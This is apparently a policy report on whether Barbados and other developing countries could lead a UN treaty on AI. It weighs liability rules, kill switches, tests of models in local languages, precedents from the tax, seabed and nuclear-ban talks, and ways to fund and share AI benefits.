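Testing AI models in local languages serves both safety and access. According to allAfrica, models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief the day before the summit on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages.

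These tests can be cheap. Speakers of the language write questions, including dangerous requests that the model should refuse, then enter them through an ordinary account and grade the answers. A few people at a university could do this once a model is on sale. Testing before release is harder for a small state because it needs the developer's cooperation, and checking whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon takes specialists that few governments employ. Under a treaty, a handful of well-equipped institutes could test for severe dangers before release, and every country could check afterwards how the model behaves in its own languages. Barbados would benefit more from the early tests if the institutes had to share their findings.

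According to allAfrica, Mottley said a frontier lab should cover the loss if its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She was answering a hypothetical question, and a treaty clause would need much more detail. The lab might argue that a criminal had instructed the agent, or that another company had built the agent using the lab's model. Even if a Barbadian court ruled for the bank, the bank would have to collect from a company that might have no assets in Barbados.

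A 1969 convention on oil pollution from ships offers a possible solution. The owner of a tanker pays for a spill up to a set limit, even if nobody proves negligence, and large tankers must carry insurance. Other member states enforce the judgment. A similar rule for AI would improve safety by giving developers a financial reason to prevent damage. It could reduce access if companies decided that a small market wasn't worth the risk. It would also divide the G77, since Argentina's president has promised to limit the liability of companies that operate AI agents.

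Mottley also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Barbados could already write this condition into contracts for models the government buys, if the seller accepted. Cutting off private users would take a law, and a treaty could require developers to block requests from a country's territory within a fixed time after its government asks.

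The switch would work for models that run on the developer's own servers, but people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it, and a hacker abroad could still direct an agent at the Barbadian bank. Using the switch would also cause more disruption as hospitals and banks came to depend on the models. It is mainly a safety measure, though it may also improve access, because a government that knows it can stop using a model may be more willing to start.

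Neither liability nor the switch would cap what a lab may build, so Nigeria, and perhaps India, might find them easier to accept than limits on frontier AI.

### Could a small state write the treaty?

El Salvador has had a more official role than Barbados but has been quieter. Its ambassador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue and had to summarise other participants' views, which left little room for El Salvador's own. In 2025 its government passed a law to attract AI companies, and that December it agreed to bring Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into its public schools. The United States would probably accept El Salvador as chair more readily than Barbados, whose prime minister has said on stage that American labs should pay for damage.

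Tajikistan, unlike Barbados, has taken a text on AI through the General Assembly. Its July 2025 resolution on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia passed by consensus, but it was regional and required nothing difficult of any state. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 300,000 people, was more ambitious on climate change. In March 2023 it persuaded the Assembly, also by consensus, to ask the International Court of Justice what duties states have to protect the climate. Law students came up with the idea and outside lawyers helped Vanuatu pursue it, so a small foreign ministry can rely on outside help. But that resolution only put questions to a court, whereas an AI treaty would have dozens of articles that other governments would want to change.

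Supporters of having small states draft the treaty argue that such states threaten nobody. The United States is unlikely to suspect Barbados of trying to overtake it in AI, and Barbados has no frontier lab to protect. The island's work on climate finance is a good test of how much this helps.

Mottley launched the Bridgetown Initiative in 2022 to change how international lenders treat countries exposed to storms and rising seas. Barbados objected to its World Bank classification as a high-income country, which shuts it out of most cheap loans even though one hurricane could destroy a large part of its economy. Mottley relied on a small group of advisers, notably the economist Avinash Persaud, and on the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who hosted a summit on the subject in Paris in 2023.

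Mottley's most successful idea was a clause that lets a country pause its debt payments after a disaster. Barbados had put such clauses in its own bonds when it restructured its debt in 2018 and 2019, so it could show lenders wording that already worked. Britain and the World Bank have since offered similar clauses to vulnerable countries. The Initiative also sought hundreds of billions of dollars in new finance, most of which has not arrived. In November, Mottley complained that "pledges are not payments" (Williams, 2026, *Mottley urges action as climate pledges decline*).

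This supports part of the argument. Lenders listened to Barbados when they might not have listened to a larger borrower, and its technical wording spread. But these were public lenders, and Barbados has a small vote at the World Bank as a member, whereas it has no vote at OpenAI or Google. None of these changes needed a new treaty, either.

The most serious objection is that Barbados lacks leverage over AI developers. A developer that disliked its conditions of sale could stop selling there and lose almost nothing. Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that governments should make the principles of his Paris Call a condition of access to their markets. The European Union could enforce such a condition. The Caribbean Community has 14 votes in the General Assembly, but its members have fewer than 20 million people in total, most of them in Haiti.

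Other countries can easily threaten small states. In October 2025 the United States said it was considering visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions against countries that backed a global charge on emissions from shipping. Governments then voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Barbados depends largely on tourism, much of it from the United States, and would have to expect similar pressure if it led the drafting of a treaty that Washington opposed.

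Barbados would also be short of staff. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, so few of Barbados's natural allies can have specialists to lend. Barbados could recruit outside experts, as Vanuatu did, but would have trouble finding independent experts on frontier models. A small mission in New York with good lawyers could write the few pages needed for a resolution to open talks, starting from Guterres's six elements, but the years of negotiation that followed would take many more staff than Barbados has.

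## What happened when developing countries led earlier treaties?

Developing countries have opened treaty talks over richer states' objections before, on taxing multinational companies, mining the deep seabed and banning nuclear weapons. The short resolution that Barbados could write to open AI talks may therefore be the easier part. In each earlier case, the governments that wanted the treaty had most of the votes, but a few others had the companies, the mining technology or the weapons.

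### The tax convention

For decades, governments worked out the rules for taxing multinationals mainly at the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. African governments wanted to move this work to the UN, where each of them has a vote. They also wanted greater rights to tax companies that earn money in their countries without having an office there. Their campaign drew on a 2015 report by a panel under former South African president Thabo Mbeki, which found that Africa was losing tens of billions of dollars a year to offshore abuse (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

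Nigeria, leading for the African Group, asked for little at first. Its November 2022 resolution committed governments only to discuss how to make tax cooperation more inclusive, including the possibility of a new agreement. The United States tried to delete the words describing that agreement but lost the vote by a wide margin, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in *African nations win UN tussle over resolution*. The UN committee then adopted the text by consensus, as Pinner (2022) reported in *UN Takes On Int'l Tax Amid Concerns From OECD Nations*.

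A year later Nigeria asked for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and lets governments add detailed protocols. Britain proposed removing the word "convention" and supporting a weaker option. ICIJ's *UN votes to create 'historic' global tax convention* reports that 107 countries voted against Britain's proposal. Governments then spent most of 2024 on the terms of reference, and a third resolution set up the negotiating committee.

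| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Second Committee opens discussions | no vote | | |
| November 2023 | Second Committee supports a framework convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| December 2023 | General Assembly confirms this | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| August 2024 | Preparatory committee approves the terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| November 2024 | Second Committee approves the start of negotiations | 125 | 9 | 46 |
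| December 2024 | General Assembly confirms this | 119 | 9 | 43 |

The August 2024 count comes from Tax Journal's *UN tax framework convention terms of reference adopted*. EY's *UN General Assembly approves Terms of Reference for Framework Convention* (2025) lists the nine countries that voted against in December 2024: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Only Argentina was a member of the Group of 77. The EU's members had voted against the 2023 resolution but abstained on this one. They still disliked the terms of reference, but they could no longer stop the talks and probably wanted a say in them.

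Ramy Youssef of Egypt chairs the committee negotiating the UN tax convention, and the co-leads of its separate workstreams write the drafts. By September 2026, the co-leads had published formal texts for the convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes, according to *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) by Eurodad, a network that campaigns for the treaty.

The committee spent most of its first session, in February 2025, deciding how it would make decisions. The African Group wanted a simple majority whenever consensus failed, the EU wanted consensus throughout, and Norway and Mexico suggested a two-thirds majority as the fallback. The committee voted 98 to 42, with ten abstentions, to reject a proposal from France and four other European countries to decide everything by consensus, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6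 February 2025* (2025). It then adopted a compromise that requires a two-thirds majority to settle the substance of a protocol but only a simple majority for the convention itself, according to *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution*, from the tax research centre ICTD.

The United States walked out of the UN tax convention negotiations on the first day, after its representative, Jonathan Shrier, called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach" (Shrier (2025), *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*). It urged other states to follow, but they all stayed, according to Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2025). The United States had also abandoned the talks on a Pandemic Agreement two weeks earlier, so its objections were not limited to taxes.

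In November 2024, the EU warned that simple-majority voting in the UN tax convention negotiations would be unacceptable and would leave its members unable to take part, according to IISD's *UNGA establishes negotiating committee for framework convention on international tax cooperation*. Three months later, the committee adopted simple-majority voting for the main treaty, but the EU's members continued to negotiate.

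The drafts have since become weaker on the African Group's main demand. The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2025) gave countries a right to tax the income companies earn from doing business there. By January, the *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026) had limited this to a right to tax "a portion" of that income. The draft that governments discussed in August 2026 mentions no such right. It says that a fair allocation of taxing rights must reflect each country's real economic contribution, and that states "shall explore and pursue cooperative approaches" to support this.

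An earlier version would also have required states to renegotiate existing tax treaties that conflicted with the article. The August draft left this requirement out, which Germany welcomed. The African Group objected that the article no longer contained a commitment and planned to propose the wording again, according to the Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). The network campaigns for a strong convention, but its report gives both sides' arguments in detail.

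A simple majority could restore the duty, but African governments would still need European governments to ratify the convention and renegotiate the treaties between them. This gives the EU more influence over the text than its 27 votes could.

The co-lead released another draft on 16 November 2026, which left several of the most important questions open, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The sixth session began in Nairobi two weeks later. On harmful tax practices, the African Group wanted to replace "explore" with "adopt", so that states would have to take concrete measures. Mexico, Switzerland and several EU countries opposed this. At the end of the first week, Ireland said for the EU that any duty to change existing commitments should apply only to states that explicitly agree to it, according to the Tax Justice Network's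 *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running updates. Three more sessions are due in 2027, and the finished texts should reach the General Assembly that September.

The African Group has so far moved the negotiations to the UN and secured a text for countries to negotiate. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) called the August session a procedural gain without a breakthrough on substance, and the first week in Nairobi did little to change that. The tax lawyer Bruce Zagaris told ICIJ in 2022 that the campaign also seemed to have pushed the OECD to include more countries in its own work. A credible proposal for AI treaty talks might similarly encourage the G20 or the AI summits to offer poorer countries more.

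India has acted as a go-between in these talks. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in February 2025 India told both sides to give up their extreme positions on voting. In August 2026 it sided with the African Group against Norway, which wanted to move the convention's objectives and principles into the preamble. But it also defended each state's freedom to design its own tax system. Nigeria and Egypt, rather than India, tabled the mandate and chaired the talks.

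Countries have disagreed least over the article on capacity-building. Under the August draft, states "shall, according to their capacity" give one another technical assistance and promote the transfer of technology and expertise. Czechia wanted to add "on a voluntary basis", and Norway wanted less prescriptive language, but both supported helping poorer countries' tax authorities. This help costs richer countries fairly little and makes the rest of the convention easier to apply.

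### The deep seabed

In August 1967 Malta, which had been independent for three years, asked the UN General Assembly to discuss the seabed beyond national waters. In November its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that states treat the area as the common heritage of mankind, that an international agency manage it, and that poor countries receive most of the benefit. Many people at the time expected a fortune from manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps of metal on the ocean floor.

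The Group of 77 took up the idea. In 1970 the Assembly voted 108 to none, with 14 abstentions, to adopt a declaration of principles based on it. The Assembly also called a conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Developing countries wanted a new International Seabed Authority to mine the nodules through its own company, the Enterprise, while industrial countries wanted an office that would license private firms.

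In 1976, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, offered a compromise in the Law of the Sea negotiations. Private firms and the Enterprise, a proposed international mining company, would both mine the seabed, and industrial countries would help the Enterprise with money and technology. So the clauses that later led the United States to reject the treaty came partly from an American offer.

Paul Engo of Cameroon chaired the committee on the seabed and wrote its negotiating texts. In 1977 the head of the American delegation, Elliot Richardson, objected to the substance of a new text and to how privately Engo had prepared it. Tommy Koh of Singapore had more success with the financial terms. His group used a computer model of a seabed mine, built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to test how each proposed charge would affect a company's profits. Neither side had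 made the model, so both could accept its results, and delegates without mining experts could follow the argument. The UN's Scientific Panel on AI could do something similar for governments that have no experts on what a safety test costs.

The conference's rules required delegates to try for consensus before voting, and required a two-thirds majority to adopt the text. Delegates avoided votes on substance for almost nine years. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his administration reopened the seabed chapter, objecting to compulsory technology transfer, limits on production and the lack of a guaranteed American seat on the Authority's council. In April 1982 the United States asked for a vote on the whole convention and lost by 130 to 4. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union were among the 17 states that abstained.

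Several industrial countries then passed or kept their own laws on seabed mining and agreed not to license overlapping sites. Meanwhile, metal prices fell and nobody started to mine. By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later. Iceland was the only Western industrial country that had ratified it, so developing countries would have had to pay for the Authority largely on their own.

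In 1990, the UN Secretary-General began informal talks to bring the industrial countries into the Law of the Sea Convention. The talks ended in July 1994 with a second agreement, which overrides the convention's seabed chapter wherever the two conflict. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

| Subject | Convention of 1982 | After the agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
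| Technology | If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, companies had to supply it on fair commercial terms | The duty no longer applies; the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate |
| Revenue | Companies paid $1 million a year, then 5% of the metals' value, rising to 12%, or a smaller charge plus a share of profits | The fixed rates are gone; the Authority sets charges in line with mining on land |
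| The Enterprise's first mine | Members financed it through interest-free loans and guaranteed debt | Members have no duty to finance it, and the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling protected countries that mine nickel on land | No ceiling |
| Later changes | Amendments that three quarters of members ratified after a review conference would bind the rest | That procedure no longer applies |
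| Reserved sites | A company explored two sites and gave one to the Authority | Kept, with some priority for the company in joint ventures |

The phrase "common heritage of mankind" also survived, as did the Authority, which is based in Jamaica. But the developing countries gave up compulsory technology transfer, the clause closest to what some of them now want on AI. They lost less in practice than it appears from the table, because no company had yet mined anything and the old clauses had never produced any technology or money. Commercial mining of the international seabed had still not begun as of 2025.

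The Group of 77 gave up its strongest clauses in the 1994 agreement, and in return Germany, Japan, Britain, France and nearly all the other industrial countries joined the Law of the Sea Convention. The United States had objected most. It signed the agreement, which met most of Reagan's objections, but the Senate has never approved it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

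India's role changed during the talks. It belonged to the Group of 77, but in 1982 the conference recognised it as a "pioneer investor" alongside France, Japan and the Soviet Union, with a protected claim to an exploration site. By the end it had both a developing country's interest in cheap technology and a miner's interest in secure rights. India's role could change in the same way during AI treaty negotiations if its companies began to build frontier models.

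### The nuclear weapons ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, which Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted in 2013 and 2014. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led a resolution to start negotiations on a ban. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. Four of the six lead countries were developing countries, but they shared the leadership with Austria and Ireland, two rich European states that did much of the organising.

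Elayne Whyte Gómez, Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, presided over the conference that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and she produced the first draft. The rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so a state that stayed away could not block them. Delegates met for about four weeks over a little more than three months and adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, which as a NATO member relies on American nuclear weapons, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

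None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, including India, which had abstained on the resolution. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, protested outside the hall on the opening day and said nearly forty countries were staying away. After the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. In 2020 the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and urged them to withdraw.

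The final text kept almost everything its supporters had asked for. It bans developing, testing, owning, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and hosting another country's. Members must help people harmed by nuclear weapons on their territory, and any member that has used or tested the weapons is responsible for helping the countries it affected. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and had more than seventy members by late 2025.

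Critics think the nuclear ban treaty failed because the states that own nuclear weapons accepted no obligations under it. The world still has roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and several nuclear powers are expanding or modernising their arsenals. The treaty broadened an existing promise not to own nuclear weapons, mostly for states that never planned to acquire any.

Supporters answer that the treaty was meant to make nuclear weapons less respectable, and that this takes decades. They point to banks and pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make the weapons, and to the American letter of 2020, which would have been pointless if the treaty had no influence. They also compare the treaty to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined that ban but used almost none of the weapons in the decades that followed. The comparison became less encouraging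 in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. Their decision suggests that a norm can weaken quickly when governments feel threatened.

The treaty has also created practical work for its members. Their first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a consensus declaration and nine decisions. According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), governments agreed on an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The countries that carried out most of the tests are not members, so the treaty cannot require them to contribute.

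The critics' argument is stronger for limits on frontier AI. The supporters may be proved right about nuclear weapons in thirty years, but a limit on a new AI model has to affect its developer before the model is released. A norm could still influence a company's investors, staff and customers in less than thirty years, particularly if governments refused to buy from companies that ignored the treaty.

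### Should an AI mandate allow voting?

Supporters of consensus usually argue that states carry out only what they have accepted. Israel's delegate told the tax committee in February 2025 that an outcome without universal acceptance would have little substantive value, according to UN Transcripts' *(7th meeting) Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025). France added that consensus is not the same as unanimity and need not let one state paralyse the work. But two large powers were enough to block a mandate at the talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

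Seeking consensus also failed to keep American support in the seabed talks. Delegates avoided votes for almost nine years, then lost that support because Americans had elected a different president. Negotiating an AI treaty would probably take long enough for the US government to change at least once, so waiting for American agreement could delay the treaty without securing US ratification.

Voting has its own drawback, which is clearest in the nuclear ban treaty. Its drafters could write a strong text quickly because almost every state that wanted a weaker one had stayed away. In the UN tax talks, the African Group can outvote the EU on the main treaty, but the drafts have still moved towards the EU's position.

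The best rule for a Global South-led process is probably to require a serious attempt at consensus, with a vote if it fails. The 2023 high-seas treaty had such a rule, and delegates adopted the text without needing the vote. A reluctant state has some reason to bargain if it could be outvoted. In the tax committee, richer countries got a promise to "exhaust every effort" to reach consensus. The African Group added that this must take account of the time available, so nobody can use the promise to run past the deadline. The chair announces when consensus has failed, acting on the bureau's recommendation, so both the chair and the bureau seats are worth competing for.

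The case for developing countries wanting a simple majority is less clear on AI than on tax. On tax, 70% of those voting yes or no opposed the French proposal, so the African Group's side could have met a two-thirds threshold. The Russian AI draft in November 2026 won only 58%. In the tax talks, several Group of 77 members outside Africa refused to support the African position on voting. ICTD points out that a two-thirds rule may protect the African Group if richer countries win over some Asian or Latin American members. On AI, where Argentina, Nigeria and Pakistan already disagree about limits, that protection could matter more than making votes easier to win.

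The mandate would settle only how the committee works. The treaty would need another rule for how its members make decisions at meetings after it takes effect. This rule could matter more for AI than for tax, because a definition of a frontier model might need changing every year or two. The definition would soon be out of date if any member could block a change, but governments might hesitate to join if a majority could impose one. In the tax talks, Italy and Spain have already argued that future meetings must not create substantive obligations for states that have not accepted them, while the African Group wants simple-majority decisions there too.

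### How far is AI different?

In all three cases, a majority could open the talks and set their scope, but it could not make the owners of a technology or a weapon take part. The industrial countries accepted the seabed regime after the others had given up its strongest duties. A clause that forced AI developers to hand over know-how would probably meet the same resistance as the 1982 clause on mining technology.

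The developing countries that formed the majority in the seabed talks had an advantage that AI negotiators would lack, because mining companies needed a treaty. The nodules lay outside every country's borders, so only a widely accepted treaty could give a company a legal right to mine them that other countries would respect. Companies wanted that right before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a mine. AI companies don't need the UN's permission to train a model in Texas, so a treaty would have to offer them something else or threaten something they want.

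AI developers look to most of the world for customers. A group of countries could agree to bar sales of AI models to their governments, banks and hospitals unless the developer reports serious incidents and tests the model in local languages. The United States would not have to ratify anything, because each member would apply the rule in its own market. Countries have no similar leverage over nuclear weapons, because the states that make them do not depend on foreign buyers.

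The tax dispute is a good test of this leverage because it involves some of the same American companies. Several governments lost patience with the OECD and taxed digital services themselves, which Bajpai notes caused friction with Washington. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had abolished its 6% levy on online advertising that April, while seeking a trade deal with the United States. Both governments seem to have decided that acting alone to tax these companies would do too much harm to their trade with the United States.

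A treaty might help by getting many countries to act together. Washington can threaten one government with tariffs fairly easily, but threatening sixty would disrupt much more of its own trade. Companies could also withhold products. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its AI models from the European Union, one of the world's richest markets, because of uncertainty about the rules. A poorer group of countries would have to expect similar decisions and have other suppliers ready. Chinese developers could fill some of the gap, but they might also undercut the treaty by offering the same service without the tests.

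Market access gives countries more leverage for some demands than for others. They can refuse to buy untested models or make sellers pay for damage. But conditions of sale cannot control a model that a company builds and uses only inside its own laboratories, and companies are unlikely to give away their most valuable know-how for access to a small market.

Delay would also hurt developing countries more in AI negotiations than it did in the seabed talks. The nodules were still on the seabed after twelve years of argument, so these countries lost very little by waiting. The African Group's first tax resolution dates from November 2022, and the finished texts are due almost five years later. If an AI treaty followed the same schedule after a first resolution in late 2027, its text would be ready in 2032. By then, a clause giving poorer countries today's processors or models would be worth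 much less than when they first asked for it. The drafters would do better to promise a level of access that rises over time.

The seabed talks suggest one tactic that could work for AI. Industrial countries had been discussing changes since 1990, but the negotiations became more urgent once the sixtieth ratification set a date for the convention to take effect without them. An AI treaty with a similar threshold could put the same pressure on the United States and China if its first members included markets that American and Chinese companies would be very reluctant to lose. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria would add far more pressure than dozens of small island states.

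## How could access, capacity and benefit-sharing become binding duties?

Even a treaty whose members included Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria would put little pressure on AI companies unless it set specific requirements for them. "Access", "capacity" and "benefit-sharing" are vague, so to turn any of them into a binding duty, negotiators would have to settle who owes what to whom, how to measure it, who pays, and what happens if it isn't delivered.

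Treaties bind states, but companies own most of the processors, models and know-how. A treaty can oblige each member state to pass laws for the companies on its territory, but this doesn't cover companies in states that stay out. Alternatively, companies can sign contracts with an international body in exchange for something they want. A contract can bind an American company even if the United States never ratifies the treaty, provided that the company wants what is offered and its government doesn't forbid it to sign.

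Governments have tried both methods in health and environmental treaties. They have found it fairly easy to agree on percentages and much harder to give companies a reason to sign.

### Vaccines in exchange for viruses

The most detailed model is Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted in May 2025. Laboratories in poorer countries often find new viruses, and companies elsewhere use them to make vaccines, which rich countries then buy first. Article 12 is meant to make each side's contribution depend on the other's.

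It works as follows, in the text reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025).

 

Laboratories quickly share samples or genetic sequences through a system that WHO coordinates, and participating manufacturers sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer must give WHO rapid access to vaccines, treatments and tests, with a target of 20% of its output as it is produced. It must donate at least 10% of its output, and it reserves the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility for its size and type. A company making ten million doses a month would donate one million and aim to sell WHO another million at an affordable price.

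Only the donation has a firm number. The article doesn't define "affordable". A table by the South Centre (2025) records Indonesia's suggestion that the price be verified production cost plus a reasonable margin, with the percentage left blank.

The system has delivered nothing yet because governments left its rules to an annex that they have been negotiating since July 2025 and still haven't finished. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year and expressly added the drafting of binding contracts to the negotiators' task (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The Agreement opens for signature only once the annex is adopted, and takes effect after 60 ratifications, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas.

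The main dispute is over when a company has to sign a benefit-sharing contract. The African Group wants countries or regions to keep the samples and data. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting the terms and signing a contract with WHO. The EU prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries warned that contracts covering everyone from the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and drive users out of the system.

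Algeria, speaking for the African Group in November 2026, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience" (quoted in Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). India and Pakistan insisted that access and benefits have equal weight. Pakistan also answered the argument that manufacturers can get pathogen sequences anyway, saying that finding a sequence is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it.

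That argument is the most serious threat to the system, since a company that can download a sequence freely has no reason to promise vaccines in return. After two more weeks of talks, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

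An older and narrower arrangement for influenza suggests that the method can work. Since 2011, vaccine makers that want flu viruses from WHO's laboratory network have signed contracts promising part of their production in a pandemic. Together, companies also contribute about $28 million a year. There has been no flu pandemic since then to test the vaccine commitments, but the companies have paid their contributions. They regularly need viruses from the network, which gives them a reason to keep paying.

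### Plants, microbes and the high seas

The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 covers genetic material from plants, animals and microbes. A company that wants to study a plant from another country must get that country's consent if the country's law requires it. The company must also agree terms with the provider, such as a fee, a share of sales or joint research. The company's government must check that it has complied, and the provider can sue if the company breaks the contract.

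The protocol has produced many certificates but little money. By late 2025 governments had issued roughly 6,300 certificates of lawful access. India issued more than half of them, so its officials know better than most how such a system works. Many contracts are confidential, so nobody has a full count of the payments. One of the better-known successes is in South Africa, where the rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay Khoi and San communities 1.5% of the price that farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was about 12 million rand (some $700,000). The scheme worked partly because the product, the industry and the communities were easy to identify.

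Genetic sequences in public databases have been much harder to deal with, because a researcher can use thousands of them without visiting any of the countries they came from. Governments responded with the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the same parent treaty. Large companies that profit from sequence data "should" pay it 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, but they are not required to. The first company to contribute, a British start-up, gave $1,000.

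The high seas treaty, which took effect in January 2026, has a stronger clause on money. Each year, its developed members must pay into a special fund half as much as they owe towards the treaty's running costs. A country that owes $1 million pays another $500,000 into the fund. Members can later replace this with payments based on the use of marine genetic material, such as a share of product sales. If they can't reach consensus, they can make the change by a three-quarters vote.

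There is little sign that the fund has paid for anything so far, and at this rate it will be small. But the drafters avoided years of argument over the value of deep-sea microbes by starting with a crude formula and leaving a better one for later, and the drafters of an AI treaty could do the same.

### Guterres's fund

The Global Fund for AI that Guterres proposed to the General Assembly in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) is less binding than any of these, because it would depend on voluntary contributions. He sorted countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no workable AI strategy. With $1 billion to $3 billion, the fund would help a group of them reach the next tier within two to four years. Countries in that tier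 have basic computing in a university or ministry, a small number of specialists and a few trials in hospitals, schools or farming.

Most of the money would come from governments and charities. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. This would raise little unless the platforms included a great many transactions. To raise $3 billion at the top rate, the fund would need donations on about $6 trillion of transactions, roughly the value of a year's online retail worldwide.

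His examples are less voluntary than his proposal. He cited a charge on airline tickets, which governments such as France collect by law and which has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. He also cited the funds that pay for telephone and internet service in remote areas, which telecom companies usually have to pay into. A voluntary fund can still grow large if donors care enough. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, mostly from voluntary donations.

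Guterres's most useful model for a treaty is the vaccine bond. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank arranges the sale of bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. Governments choose whether to pledge, but once they do, they owe the money to a body that has borrowed against the pledge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends AI bonds, and debt relief for countries that reach agreed targets. Debt relief would free money without a new donation, though a heavily indebted country might have better uses for the money than AI.

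In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion and called it "less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). That is true only of the few companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. Since then, no company or government appears to have publicly pledged money to the fund. The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone on AI financing as completed because the milestone was to submit a report.

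The timing is poor. Development aid is shrinking sharply, and Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN itself was at risk of "imminent financial collapse" (Franczak and Abrar, 2026, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*).

A treaty could replace donations with compulsory contributions. If every UN member paid into a fund of $1 billion a year on the scale used for the UN's regular budget, the United States would owe about $220 million, China $200 million and India $11 million. If only developed countries paid, they would have to cover China's $200 million or accept a smaller fund. Compulsory contributions can go unpaid. Franczak and Abrar note record arrears at the UN, even though a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly.

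### What would $3 billion buy?

If the fund spent its entire $3 billion on computing, at $3 an hour for one advanced processor, it could buy a billion hours, enough to run about 114,000 processors continuously for a year. Divided equally among 134 developing countries, that would be about 850 processors each.

Rental prices depend on the chip and the supplier. In late 2025, specialist cloud companies rented out Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, for around $2 an hour, while the largest cloud companies charged closer to $4.

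| Price per processor-hour | Hours for $3 billion | Processors running for a year | Processors for each of 134 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.5 billion | 171,000 | 1,280 |
| $3 | 1 billion | 114,000 | 850 |
| $4 | 750 million | 86,000 | 640 |

By 2025 xAI had about 200,000 processors at its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Even at the lowest price, the fund would give 134 countries combined less computing power than that one data centre, and only for a year.

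A share of 850 processors is still useful, though it could not train a frontier model. It provides about 7.5 million processor-hours a year, slightly more than Meta used to train the middle-sized version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A university could adapt existing models to local languages with a small fraction of that, leaving the rest for hospitals, startups and researchers.

The real share would be smaller, since Guterres also wants the fund to pay for skills, data and national strategies. If a quarter of the money were spent on processors over three years, each country would have about 70 processors. He intends to concentrate on the countries with the least, which makes more sense than giving the richer members of the Group of 77 an equal share.

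### Writing the clauses

A treaty could share more than computing time. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis divide the possibilities into sharing resources, access and profits. The table uses these categories to turn the main demands into duties, and adds help for regulators.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Measure | Who pays | On default |
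|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to a fund | Member states, to the fund | Share of UN contributions, later of AI revenue | Taxpayers, later AI companies | Interest, then loss of a vote on spending |
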